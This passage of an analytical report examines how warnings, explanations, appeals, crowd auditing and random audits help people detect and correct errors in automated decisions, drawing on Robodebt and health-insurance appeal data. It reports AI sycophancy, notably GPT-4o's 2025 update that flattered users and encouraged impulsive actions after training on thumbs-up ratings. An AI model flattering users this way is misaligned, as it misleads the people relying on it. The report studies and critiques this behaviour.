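| Smith and colleagues | Promoted a harmful belief | Notice, tutorial and labels on replies | 0.50 |

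The confidence intervals for both explicit banners include an effect of 0.15 on feeling right, so the two warnings may have had similar effects. A small reduction can be half the influence of a ten-minute political argument but only a small part of the difference between a chatbot that approves of someone's conduct and one that condemns it.

If warnings about persuasion do work better, the most likely reason is that the political chatbot argued against the user's opinion, while the flattering one agreed with it. A user who distrusts either chatbot can keep their original opinion, but in the flattering chatbot's case that is the opinion it supported. Suppose a refused loan applicant believes that the bank treated her unfairly, and a chatbot agrees. If she then reads that the chatbot flatters people, she may ignore its reply, but she has learned nothing about the bank's side and has no new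 reason to change her mind. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective.

The subject of the conversation seems less important. Ibrahim and colleagues cite work by Marvel and Ju, which found that warning labels did not stop flattering chatbots from making people overconfident in political discussions. If that is right, warnings can also fail in politics when the chatbot takes the user's side.

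The political warning also differed from the banners in mentioning motives rather than describing a habit. People may resist more when they think somebody is trying to manipulate them. But adding the chatbot's exact instructions to the political warning made no detectable difference. Disclosing a motive did not protect people from bad advice in the coin-jar experiment either. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a shopping experiment in which "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the influence of a chatbot's promotions.

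The timing and length of a warning may also matter. Participants in the political experiments read a paragraph before they started, while those with a banner could ignore a line or two of text above the chat. DISARM's success suggests that interrupting people helps, but DISARM also gave them much more information than the other warnings did.

Finally, people may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Orchinik and Rand asked people for their opinion before and after the conversation, so a participant who had read about manipulation could guess that changing their opinion would make them look gullible. The charity choice in the first experiment makes this less of a concern, but it was only one of five items in the combined score. The same pressure could explain the banners' effect on trust, since people who have read that a chatbot agrees with everyone know they should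 not call it objective.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

To test which explanation is right, researchers could randomly assign people to a chatbot that argues for or against their existing opinion on the same question. Before the conversation, one group would read that the chatbot's developer had instructed it to take that side. Another would read that chatbots like this one tend to take that side, and a third would read an unrelated text of the same length. People would give their opinion before and after the conversation.

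If warnings fail because people have an ally in the chatbot, both warnings should work against the opposing chatbot and neither against the agreeing one. If motives matter most, the warning about instructions should work better in both cases. The researchers could show the same words as a banner to other groups to test whether the warning's position matters. They should also include a group that answers twice without a conversation, to measure how much opinions change on their own.

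Researchers could reduce the pressure on participants to give the expected answer by asking for their opinion again weeks later in a survey that seems unrelated, or by measuring a choice that costs them money. If the chatbot had a good case in half of the conversations and a bad one in the other half, the experiment would also show whether the warnings made people more discerning.

Ibrahim and colleagues planned for 700 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations. A study testing whether a warning has an effect of this size against an opponent but none against an ally would need about 1,400 people in each of four groups, or 5,600 in total, for that comparison alone.

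### Machines, tools and companions

Short descriptions can also change what people think an AI system is. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed three groups of people different videos, each under five minutes. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and covered the tasks they suit. The third presented them as companions with intentions of their own. The videos were otherwise nearly identical, and a fourth group saw none.

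Among 470 people, those who watched the companion video were more likely than the others to think that language models had mental capacities such as having intentions or remembering things. The difference was modest, at 2.8 against 2.4 on a seven-point scale. The same effect appeared nine months later in a new group of 604 people.

The second group also answered eight difficult factual questions with the help of prepared answers from an imaginary language model. Half of the prepared answers were wrong. People agreed with the model about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen, so changing how they thought of the system did not noticeably change how much they relied on it.

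The machine video did make people warier of answers that contradicted themselves. Those who had watched it agreed with 57% of these answers, compared with 62% for participants as a whole. The researchers had put contradictions in as many right answers as wrong ones, so this caution didn't help people find the errors. It could help with a real system if contradictions are a sign of mistakes there.

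The companion video was also unlikely to have much effect when the questions were factual. Someone looking up a fact has little reason to care whether the system is a companion, but someone asking about a quarrel with a friend might well take a companion's approval more seriously than a machine's. Chen and colleagues note that the videos might have different effects in more personal situations, which they did not test.

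## Whether people affected by a decision notice that it is wrong and contest it

A loan applicant who is refused by mistake can get the decision corrected only if she notices the mistake, knows she can ask for a review, and asks for one. If the refusal letter lists a debt she has already repaid, she will probably see the mistake but may think the decision is final. Even if she knows she can ask for a review, she may find it easier to apply to another bank.

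A description of a bank's software can help someone notice that a decision is wrong, but whether she can contest it depends largely on what the bank offers her. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) identifies five barriers to contesting a decision, one of which is opacity, where people do not know why the decision went against them. The paper argues that research and regulation concentrate on opacity, although people also need access to evidence, somewhere to appeal, clear standards and effective remedies.

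People can also contest a decision without noticing anything wrong with it. For example, an applicant who is refused a loan they urgently need may appeal in the hope of a different answer.

### Experiments on how fair a decision feels

Most experiments on decision subjects measure whether people feel that a decision was fair, not whether they can tell that it was wrong. For example, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, gave 267 people descriptions of a fictional process for approving loans. The descriptions varied in whether they included an explanation, a human overseeing the software or a right to contest the decision, and in whether the loan was for a home or a holiday.

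Explanations improved people's opinion of the information they received, and a right to contest improved their opinion of the procedure. Human oversight and the purpose of the loan made no detectable difference. Even when the process included appeals, people sometimes rated their say and their influence over the outcome as low.

The experiment did not vary whether the decisions were right, so it can't show whether explanations help people notice wrong ones. Higher fairness ratings might even be a bad sign, because an applicant who finds a wrong refusal fairer when the bank explains it clearly has less reason to contest it. Similarly, in Hunsicker and colleagues' study, explanations kept people's ratings of job applicants closer to the AI's wrong scores.

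Earlier results were mixed, according to Yurrita and colleagues. In 2018, Reuben Binns and colleagues compared styles of explanation across several scenarios. When people saw only one style, differences between the scenarios obscured any effect of the explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues tested several designs for an appeal process, and none made people see the decisions as fairer. In 2022, Jakob Schoeffer and colleagues found that people thought more highly of the information they received when they got more of it, but that explanations also made them question how the process worked.

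Schoeffer's second finding is the most relevant to whether people contest decisions, because someone who questions a process may go on to challenge it. But such doubts help correct errors only if people have more of them when the decision is wrong. To test this, researchers would have to show people both right and wrong decisions.

Other work also focuses on perceptions. *Perceptions of Fairness and Trustworthiness Based on Explanations* (Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl) compared human with automated decisions, and *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) examined how the choice of decision-maker affects perceived fairness. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) asked laypeople to evaluate explanations in written scenarios. In one scenario, Jane asks her bank's chatbot whether she was refused a loan because of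 her age, her retirement or something else. People can judge how good the chatbot's explanation is without knowing whether Jane should appeal.

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) comes a little closer to measuring contestation, though it measured how much people value the option to appeal, not whether they use it. Job seekers judged descriptions of hiring processes that differed in features such as a right of appeal, an explanation and an audit for bias. They valued a right of appeal slightly more when a human took part in the decision than when AI decided alone. The difference was 2.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 4.7, and was not significant in a second statistical model. If people wanted appeals mainly as protection against machines, they would probably value them more when AI decided alone. Perhaps they think an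 appeal is worth more when there is somebody to hear it.

To test this directly, researchers could give each person a file about themselves and a refusal based on it, with a mistake planted in half of the files. They could then compare how often people with and without a planted mistake asked for a review.

The kind of explanation would probably matter in such a test. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that telling people what would have changed the result is an inefficient way to reveal errors in data or computation. It proposes letting people try a limited number of hypothetical changes themselves, much as Citron and Pasquale suggested for credit histories. But an applicant would need a reason to try and would need to know which facts to enter.

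Someone affected by a decision might also need help contesting it. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) found in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* that decision subjects wanted to work with others to make sense of a decision, to have support in contesting it, and to be told clearly who was responsible.

### What chatbot users notice and question

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice errors in an AI system's reasoning. They showed each of 800 people one AI judgement about whether the behaviour in an illustrated scenario was acceptable, along with the steps that led to it. In some cases the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. Participants then answered whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

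The last column of the table shows how well people told each kind of flawed reasoning from sound reasoning, calculated from the percentages.

| Planted error | Participants who reported an error | Trust in the system, out of 7 | Discrimination (d') |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 3.2 | Not applicable |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.2 | 1.4 |

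These d' values are higher than in most of the studies of AI advice, where d' was often below 0.5. One reason may be that the researchers asked people outright whether there was an error, which chatbots and banks seldom do. When the reasoning used confident phrases such as "without doubt", the odds that people reported an error fell by about 40%, but their trust in the system did not change.

People who agreed with the AI's judgement were also less likely to report an error. A refused applicant wanted a different answer, so she may look harder for mistakes than a chatbot user who likes the answer she got. But she may have to spot missing steps, which are the hardest errors to notice. People overlooked about 60% of them, and a refusal letter is more likely to leave something out than to contradict itself. Park and colleagues also found that missing steps were the most common error in the reasoning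 of six AI models.

In ordinary use, nobody asks people to look for errors. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed how people responded to chatbots in 98,007 real conversations, which contained 368,644 replies to an answer that the user could have checked. Users questioned the answer in 28.7% of these replies, either by asking for support ("What is your source?") or by disputing it, and carried on in the rest.

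This percentage does not measure how often users detect errors, because Biswas and Lin did not establish which answers were wrong. A user who asks "Are you sure?" may have noticed a mistake or may ask that every time. The records also don't show when users looked up the answer elsewhere, or noticed a mistake and closed the chat. Some of the conversations may not be typical, because users chose to share them publicly. A language model classified the replies. One person checked samples and agreed with about nine in ten of the replies it had labelled as questioning, but nobody measured how much questioning it missed.

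In the top tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, over 70% of replies contained questioning. Conversations asking for technical help reached this level more often (14.0%) than those asking for writing (5.2%). This is probably because people can see a chatbot's code fail when they run it, but have no similar test for a weak paragraph.

Questioning one answer did not seem to make people much more vigilant about the next. They were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question an answer if they had questioned the previous one, but most of this gap came from differences between conversations. Within a conversation, the estimated change ranged from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 8, depending on the method and the conversation's length.

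The chatbots gave users little to check. About 32% of answers contained language that appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address, although links had helped people in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The 32% figure may be too high, because the software that searched for such language was right only about two-thirds of the time. Users questioned answers slightly more often when the chatbot expressed uncertainty. Such phrases may prompt checking, but the chatbot may also have expressed more uncertainty about questions that users would have doubted anyway.

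### How many people appeal against health insurers

Contesting an official decision takes more effort than objecting to a chatbot's answer, which a user can do by typing one more line. KFF, a health policy research organisation, publishes some of the best figures on how many people contest decisions, using data from American health insurance. The figures cover denials of all kinds and do not separate those that involved AI.

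KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) uses data from plans that people buy for themselves on the government website HealthCare.gov. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's Medicare programme, and gives some figures for traditional Medicare.

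| Programme | What the patient wanted | Denials | Share appealed | Appeals that succeeded at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCare.gov plans, 2024 | Payment for treatment already received, within the plan's network | About 85 million | 0.3% | About 34% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Approval before treatment | 4.1 million | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | Approval before treatment, for a few services | About 72,000 | 6.4% | 28.7% |

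The 0.3% appeal rate makes people seem more passive than they are. Insurers gave administrative reasons for a quarter of the HealthCare.gov denials, and these reasons include duplicate claims, which a patient has no reason to contest. People still waiting for treatment also have more reason to appeal than people who have already had it, which could explain part of the difference between the programmes.

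Many people do not know that they can appeal. In a 2023 survey by KFF, 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, 51% were unsure and 9% thought they did not. Among people with plans from the HealthCare.gov marketplace and its state equivalents, 34% knew of the right, compared with 58% of people on Medicare. Only one in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance in the past year had filed a formal appeal. These percentages describe different groups, but they suggest that many people who know about the right do not use it.

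People who don't know they can contest a decision could learn this from a sentence such as "You can ask an independent doctor to review this decision", and they would not need a mental model of the insurer's software to understand it. They might still lack the time or the medical records that an appeal may require.

If an insurer reverses 80.7% of appealed denials, the share of all its denials that were mistaken could still be different, because people who appeal are a selected group who may have stronger cases, more at stake or a doctor who helps them. A successful appeal also does not always mean that the original decision was wrong. As KFF points out, the first request may have lacked documents that the insurer needed.

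Traditional Medicare's figures for 2022 suggest how much selection can matter:

| Service | Share of denials appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Medical equipment and supplies | 1.5% | 63.9% |
| Certain hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% |
| Non-emergency ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% |

Very few people appealed over equipment, and most of them won, perhaps because only those with a very strong case thought it worth the trouble. But low appeal rates do not always come with high success rates. Among the large Medicare Advantage insurers, Kaiser had both the lowest share of denials appealed (1.6%) and the lowest share of appeals that succeeded (51.0%).

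Medicare Advantage patients got about 380,000 denials changed on appeal in 2024, all of which would have stood if nobody had objected. Nobody knows how many of the 3.6 million denials that weren't appealed would also have been changed.

### A false assumption in Australia's Robodebt scheme

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme known as Robodebt to reclaim welfare benefits that it believed it had overpaid. The scheme relied on a simple automated rule, not machine learning. Its mistake affected hundreds of thousands of people, though one sentence could have revealed it. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), investigated the failure, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the inquiry's overview.

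Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office held only the total an employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole year. If this total did not match what the person had declared, the Department of Human Services asked the person to explain the difference online. If the person did not respond, could not explain it or agreed with the employer's total, the software generally divided that total evenly across the fortnights.

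Suppose a woman earns $26,000 working for the first 13 fortnights of a year. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully declares this.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Her real earnings per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| Her earnings according to the averaging rule | $1,000 | $1,000 |

If her benefit was $500 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for every dollar she earned above $100, the software would calculate that she should have received only $50 a fortnight. That would make an overpayment of $450 in each of 13 fortnights, or $5,850. The department also charged a 10% penalty, so it would bill her $6,435 when she owed nothing.

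Income averaging works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits have incomes that vary. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* singles out students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

In its first letter, the department told people to confirm or correct their employer's name and their earnings for the period. The woman in the example would have seen the correct figure, $26,000, and might well have confirmed it. Nobody warned her that the department would use her answer to calculate a debt by averaging, and the debt notice that followed did not explain the calculation. She was in much the same position as the self-employed applicant who checked the bank's figure for her average income and found it accurate.

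The letter could have included the sentence "We have assumed that you earned the same amount in every fortnight of the year." Anyone who had worked for only half the year would have known this was false. The rule also meets all three conditions that Popowski and colleagues set for a predictable algorithm, because equal fortnightly pay is a single, familiar idea and the software applied it as a reader would expect. The department would not have needed statistics about the rule's errors, since people could have worked out from the assumption who was likely to be affected.

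The Royal Commission recommended that government departments explain automated decisions in plain language on their websites, offer a clear path to review and make the rules available to independent experts. The Australian Government accepted the recommendations, at least in principle. But people who don't open a privacy policy when they join a website may not look up a department's methods, so a sentence in the letter would probably have reached more of them.

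It would still have missed many people. In trials of the scheme in 2015, only about 40% of people contacted the department. Some of the debts went back five years, and people had moved house or stopped checking their online accounts. When they didn't reply, the scheme applied averaging automatically.

Those who did notice a mistake often struggled to prove it. The department expected them to show what they had earned years before, although its website had told people to keep their payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed. Staff had left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters to force people to respond online. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that people often could not resolve the matter by phone or at an office of Centrelink, the government's benefits service.

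Before Robodebt, officers reviewed about 20,000 cases a year and contacted people and employers before raising a debt. From September 2016, the new system sent 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

Reporters and welfare organisations identified the fault within months. In December 2016 and January 2017, newspapers and social media carried many accounts of plainly wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service told the minister that averaging was producing them. Many people knew their debt was wrong, but the reason was easier to see after comparing many cases.

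Far fewer people took their case to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions. The Royal Commission found 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied with a debt because the department had relied on averaging, and 114 in which it accepted averaging, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. A minister gave the first number as 424 in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The government refunded about 381,000 people. Even if each of the 431 cases involved a different person who later received a refund, they would be only about one in 900 of those refunded. The tribunal figures exclude people who persuaded the department to drop a debt without an appeal.

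While the scheme was running, the department used the low number as a defence. A spokeswoman told YourLifeChoices, an Australian website, that the debts the tribunal had set aside made up less than 0.1% of reviews that had ended in a debt. The percentage may have been correct, but it didn't show whether the debts that nobody had appealed were lawful. The department had used the same unlawful method to calculate debts that people contested and debts that they paid without complaint. The Commission counted 545 tribunal decisions about averaging, and 79% of them went against the department.

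Successful appeals did not stop the scheme either. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that the department's use of averaging was unlawful, and ruled the same way four more times that year. Decisions at this level of the tribunal were private. The department could have appealed to a higher level, where the rulings would have become public, but it did not. It followed the tribunal's instructions in each case and went on averaging other people's incomes.

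In 2019, after one woman challenged her debt in the Federal Court, the department recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge ruled on averaging. The government stopped using the method that November, more than two and a half years after Carney's first ruling. Shortly afterwards, it settled a second case and accepted a court declaration that averaging alone could not establish a debt. In a later judgment, quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review*, the Federal Court concluded that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal's decisions or appealing them to a court.

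## What follows for oversight that relies on affected people

A bank that waits for refused applicants to complain is relying on them to oversee its software. Whether this works depends on four steps. The table shows the probability of each step if the earlier ones have happened, using figures invented for illustration.

| Step | What has to happen after a wrong refusal | Assumed probability |
|---|---|---|
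| Visible | The applicant can see something that would show the decision is wrong | 0.5 |
| Noticed | She recognises it | 0.4 |
| Contested | She asks for a review | 0.1 |
| Corrected | The bank reverses the decision | 0.6 |

Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.012, so the bank corrects 1.2% of its errors. If a better description raised noticing from 0.4 to 0.6, it would correct 1.8%. If a sentence about how to appeal raised contesting from 0.1 to 0.3, it would correct 3.6%.

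Doubling any of the four probabilities doubles the result, so the smallest one leaves the most room for improvement. With these figures, the number of corrections would rise 2.5-fold if people noticed every error they could, and tenfold if they contested every error they noticed. Nobody has measured all four steps for a real system, but the low appeal rates in American health insurance suggest that contesting is often the weakest. If half of the errors are invisible to the people they affect, at most half can be corrected, however much the other three steps improve.

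### Revealing a fault without correcting most cases

The first three steps imply that 2% of the people harmed by an error complain. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody complains is 0.98 raised to the power of the number of people harmed. That is 82% for a fault that harms 10 people and 13% for one that harms 100. For a fault that harms 10,000, it is practically zero, and the bank can expect about 200 complaints.

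Complaints are therefore a good way to detect common faults but not rare ones, and a poor way to correct either. If the bank upholds 60% of the 200 complaints, it corrects 120 decisions, and the other 9,880 stand unless it looks for them.

The bank also has to recognise the 200 valid complaints among the unfounded ones. Suppose it makes a million decisions, 10,000 of them wrong, and 0.5% of the people who received a correct decision also complain. That adds 4,950 unfounded complaints, so only about 4% of all complaints are valid. The next table shows how the two improvements would change this, assuming that the better description affects only people who received a wrong decision and that the sentence about appeals makes everyone three times as likely to complain.

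| | Errors corrected | Complaints to review | Share that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 120 | 5,150 | 3.9% |
| Better description | 180 | 5,250 | 5.7% |
| Sentence about appeals | 360 | 15,450 | 3.9% |
| Both | 540 | 15,750 | 5.7% |

The sentence about appeals leads to more corrected errors but triples the work. The description helps applicants less, but it makes each complaint more informative because it helps people tell wrong decisions from right ones.

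When so few complaints are valid, reviewers can easily do more harm than good. If they uphold 60% of valid complaints and 10% of unfounded ones, they correct 120 decisions and wrongly reverse 495. To correct more decisions than they wrongly reverse, they would have to uphold fewer than 2.4% of the unfounded complaints, which implies a d' of about 2.2. People judging AI advice in experiments have seldom come close to that. Unlike those participants, reviewers can receive new evidence with a complaint, such as a receipt for a repaid debt. Lending to someone by mistake may also do less harm than refusing someone by mistake.

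### Errors that nobody complains about

Some errors go unreported because the people affected welcome the result. An applicant whom the software wrongly approves has no reason to object, at least until she can't make the payments. A patient whom a system wrongly declares healthy will probably be relieved. If 4,000 of the bank's 10,000 errors are wrong approvals, the bank will hear only about the other 6,000 and may conclude that its software is too strict. Loosening the software would then produce more wrong approvals, which would also go unreported.

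Other errors, such as the 15-point deduction for women, show up only when someone compares applicants, so a clearer letter about one applicant's case does little to reveal them.

People may also like the error. For example, a user may rate a chatbot's flattering reply highly, and the company may then train the next version on that rating.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

Something like this happened in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including one that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that rewarded the model during training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward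 signal, which had been holding flattery in check, and that user ratings can favour agreeable replies.

Users favoured the new version before its release too, when OpenAI gave it to a small number of them and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old version. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the checks before release tested specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' response over the testers' and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

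The release began on a Thursday and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday started restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. VentureBeat (2025) reports that the withdrawal followed widespread public reports of flattery, including support for delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI says it was monitoring "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback", and in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* it thanks everyone who spoke up. The complaints clearly contributed, although neither statement establishes that OpenAI would have kept the update without them.

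Ratings and complaints probably conflicted because they measured different things. A thumbs-up rates one reply, and usually comes from the person the reply flatters. People who complained in public could compare the model with the version they had used the week before and see what it was telling other people. If the chatbot had always flattered its users, they would have had no such contrast to notice. In one small experiment, half of the participants did not notice that one chatbot was more sycophantic than another, even with the two side by side.

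It also helped that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If only one in 100,000 had complained, OpenAI would have received 5,000 complaints. But Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, point out that this fault was unusually easy to share, because it affected almost everyone and screenshots of it were funny or shocking. They contrast it with stories on Reddit about people who developed delusions over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. A long personal story is harder to recognise as part of a pattern. Many of these cases had also started before the update, so withdrawing it could not have solved the problem.

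Publicity is also a poor measure of harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that because counts of AI incidents come mostly from news reports, a rise may reflect growing media interest rather than growing danger.

OpenAI could correct the fault for everyone at once by restoring an old version, without finding out who had been affected, but it could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice. A bank that discovers a fault has to repair the software and also reopen past decisions.

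### Users who compare results

No single remedy repairs the whole chain.

| Remedy | Step it mainly repairs | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour description | Noticed | A fault that the company already knows about |
| Notice of the right to appeal | Contested | Somebody to hear the appeal |
| Auditing by groups of users | Visible and noticed | A system that people can test, or results they can share |
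| Data for advocates and journalists | Visible and contested | Figures on many decisions |
| Random audits | Replaces the first three | A way to establish which decisions were wrong |
| Trained overseers | Corrected | Authority, and knowledge of how the system errs |

Hong Shen and colleagues introduced the term "everyday algorithm auditing" for ordinary users discovering and investigating a fault together. In a well-known case, Twitter users suspected that the site's image-cropping software favoured white faces over Black ones. *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues, 2022) describes how these users tested the software on many pictures, posted evidence for and against the theory, and built on each other's results. The same paper mentions Apple Card holders who reported gender bias in their credit limits, which none of them could have detected from their own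 limit alone.

DeVos and colleagues then studied how people do this. They asked 23 people to search Google Images for harmful bias while thinking aloud, to keep a diary of any harmful bias they found online over 14 days, and to discuss some of the cases in groups. The diaries contained 160 reports with evidence, on subjects including race, disability, age and religion. Participants received $5 per report, up to $30 each, so at least 22 of the reports must have been unpaid.

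Personal experience strongly influenced where participants looked and how they interpreted what they found. It helped them recognize problems that a company's own staff might miss, but it leaves gaps wherever nobody in the group has the relevant experience. For example, nobody who volunteered for the study described themselves as very conservative. The participants had also agreed to look for bias, so their reports are evidence of what people can find when they try, but not of how many would notice the same things while searching for a picture.

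A short instruction can help people test an AI system. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) began by watching 11 people test a program that turns text into pictures. The participants found more to comment on when they asked for pictures of places they had lived or jobs they knew, but most did not think of doing this until the researchers suggested it. The suggestion directed them to the outputs they were best able to judge, without giving them any information about the system.

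Deng and colleagues later built a website where users compare pictures, discuss what they find and write structured reports. After 45 people had used it for three weeks, the researchers showed the results to ten people who work on generative AI in industry. The ten found the reports useful and could imagine using the website in their work. The study didn't test whether the reports led any developer to fix a fault.

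Laypeople can find faults that specialists have missed. Stanford HAI reports that a group testing Perspective API, a widely used program that rates how toxic a comment is, found problems experts already knew about and some new ones. But users can also be wrong. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that participants in such audits may reason from folk theories and often disagree. Twitter's users could deal with this by trying more pictures.

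Loan applicants can't test a bank's system by submitting 1,000 applications, because the bank won't let them. They could share their refusal letters, but they would first have to find each other. Collective auditing therefore suits chatbots and search engines better than decisions about individuals. It has limits even for chatbots. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) observes that people can ask generative systems far more than any fixed group of auditors could cover. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) notes that audits can miss harms that arise from the way a personalised system interacts with one user.

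### Counting complaints by group

When people can't find each other, somebody else can put their complaints together. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose a statistical test for this. It compares a group's share of the complaints with its share of everyone the system decides about. Suppose that self-employed people make up 10% of applicants but 17.5% of those who complain, so that they are over-represented by a factor β of 1.75. They might simply complain more readily. Let b be the most by which their number of complaints per error could exceed the average. Then their risk of a wrong decision, relative to the average, is at least

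β / b

If b is 1.25, the relative risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4. The test repeats the comparison for every group as complaints arrive, and allows for the differences that so many checks will turn up by chance.

The researchers tried the test on reports to the American system for monitoring vaccine side effects. Doctors had noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid vaccinations in early 2021. One version of the test would have picked out men aged 18 to 29, from among 29 groups defined by age and sex, on 23 March, after 61 reports. It could do this only because someone had already suspected myocarditis and knew which reports to count.

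They also simulated complaints from about 183,000 people whom three large American mortgage lenders had refused, to find groups that were often refused despite having low debts for their income. With the least strict threshold, the same version of the test needed between 400 and 640 complaints on average. The groups it found first had about 1.7 times the average rate of such refusals, even when the people in the worst financial position complained most. With the strictest threshold, it needed between about 4,600 and 16,400 complaints. A faster version was less reliable, and in one setting it found groups with a rate only 5% above average.

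Unfounded complaints could badly weaken the method where errors are rarer. Suppose self-employed people are 10% of the bank's million applicants but receive 4,000 of its 10,000 wrong decisions, four times the average rate. At the complaint rates assumed earlier, they would make 80 valid complaints and 480 unfounded ones. They would account for 40% of valid complaints but only 10.9% of all complaints, barely more than their share of applicants. The bank should therefore review complaints before counting them, provided its reviewers can reliably tell which are valid.

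Counting can lead to corrections for people who never complained. If all 4,000 errors come from one rule, such as averaging self-employed people's income, the bank can change the rule and rerun the affected applications. This would correct 40% of its errors, compared with 5.4% if it helped more people notice and contest errors but corrected only the cases of those who complained.

### Descriptions for advocates and journalists

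The mortgage data in that experiment came from reports of lenders' decisions, which American law requires lenders to file and a regulator publishes every year. Hardly any applicant will ever read this kind of description, but in 2021 journalists at The Markup used the records to show that large racial disparities in loan approvals remained after accounting for applicants' finances.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's case against disclosure is weaker for such data, because a journalist or a debt adviser has the time to read a long document and can compare thousands of cases. A description for these readers does not need to be short. It could include error rates for each group, how the bank measured them, when it changed the software, how many people complained, and how many complaints it upheld. The applicant's letter could then contain one sentence naming an organisation that has read the description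 and can help her.

Where companies publish nothing, intermediaries can collect the data themselves. Dai, Raji and colleagues describe two examples. Volunteers installed Mozilla's browser extension RegretsReporter to record YouTube recommendations they regretted watching, and the resulting study found that people who did not speak English were worst affected. FairFare collects drivers' pay records from ride-hailing apps, and its figures have helped drivers organise and influenced legislation. In both cases, people already suspected the problem, and the statistics made it harder for companies to dismiss their experiences as exceptions. But usually only the company can correct the problem, and YouTube never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm in response to the study.

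How an intermediary handles complaints also matters. The US consumer finance regulator passes each complaint to the company concerned, which has to reply. This helps the person who complained, but as far as Dai and colleagues know, patterns in the complaints have not led to further enforcement or new laws, although academics have found troubling patterns in the data. The vaccine system instead looks for side effects that are unusually common and focuses less on any single report.

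### Random audits

An auditor who checks randomly chosen decisions does not need anyone to notice an error or complain. This is the only remedy here that reliably finds errors in people's favour. If the bank checked 1,000 of its million decisions at random and found ten errors, it could conclude that between about 0.5% and 1.8% of all its decisions were wrong. It could not estimate that rate by reviewing five times as many complaints, because people who complain are not typical.

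Complaints are better than random samples for finding individual errors. In the example, about 39 in every 1,000 complaints are valid, while 1,000 random decisions contain about ten errors. A random sample of that size would include only about 100 self-employed people, with four errors among them, which is too few to draw firm conclusions about that group. An auditor who suspected a problem could instead check 1,000 self-employed applicants and 1,000 others, and would expect to find about 40 errors in the first group and seven in the second. Complaints and users' own investigations can give auditors reason to suspect a problem, which they can then measure this way.

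Auditors still have to know which decisions were wrong. They can check a debt against a bank statement. But to find out whether refused applicants would have repaid, the bank would have to lend to a few randomly chosen applicants its software would have refused, and most banks would be reluctant to do that.

Hacohen argues in *User-based algorithmic auditing* that platforms have a conflict of interest when they audit themselves, and that hiring outside auditors does not fully remove it. Publishing audit results can put pressure on companies. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas* cites an audit that publicly named the makers of face analysis software whose accuracy differed between groups of people. The companies then improved their products.

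### Trained overseers

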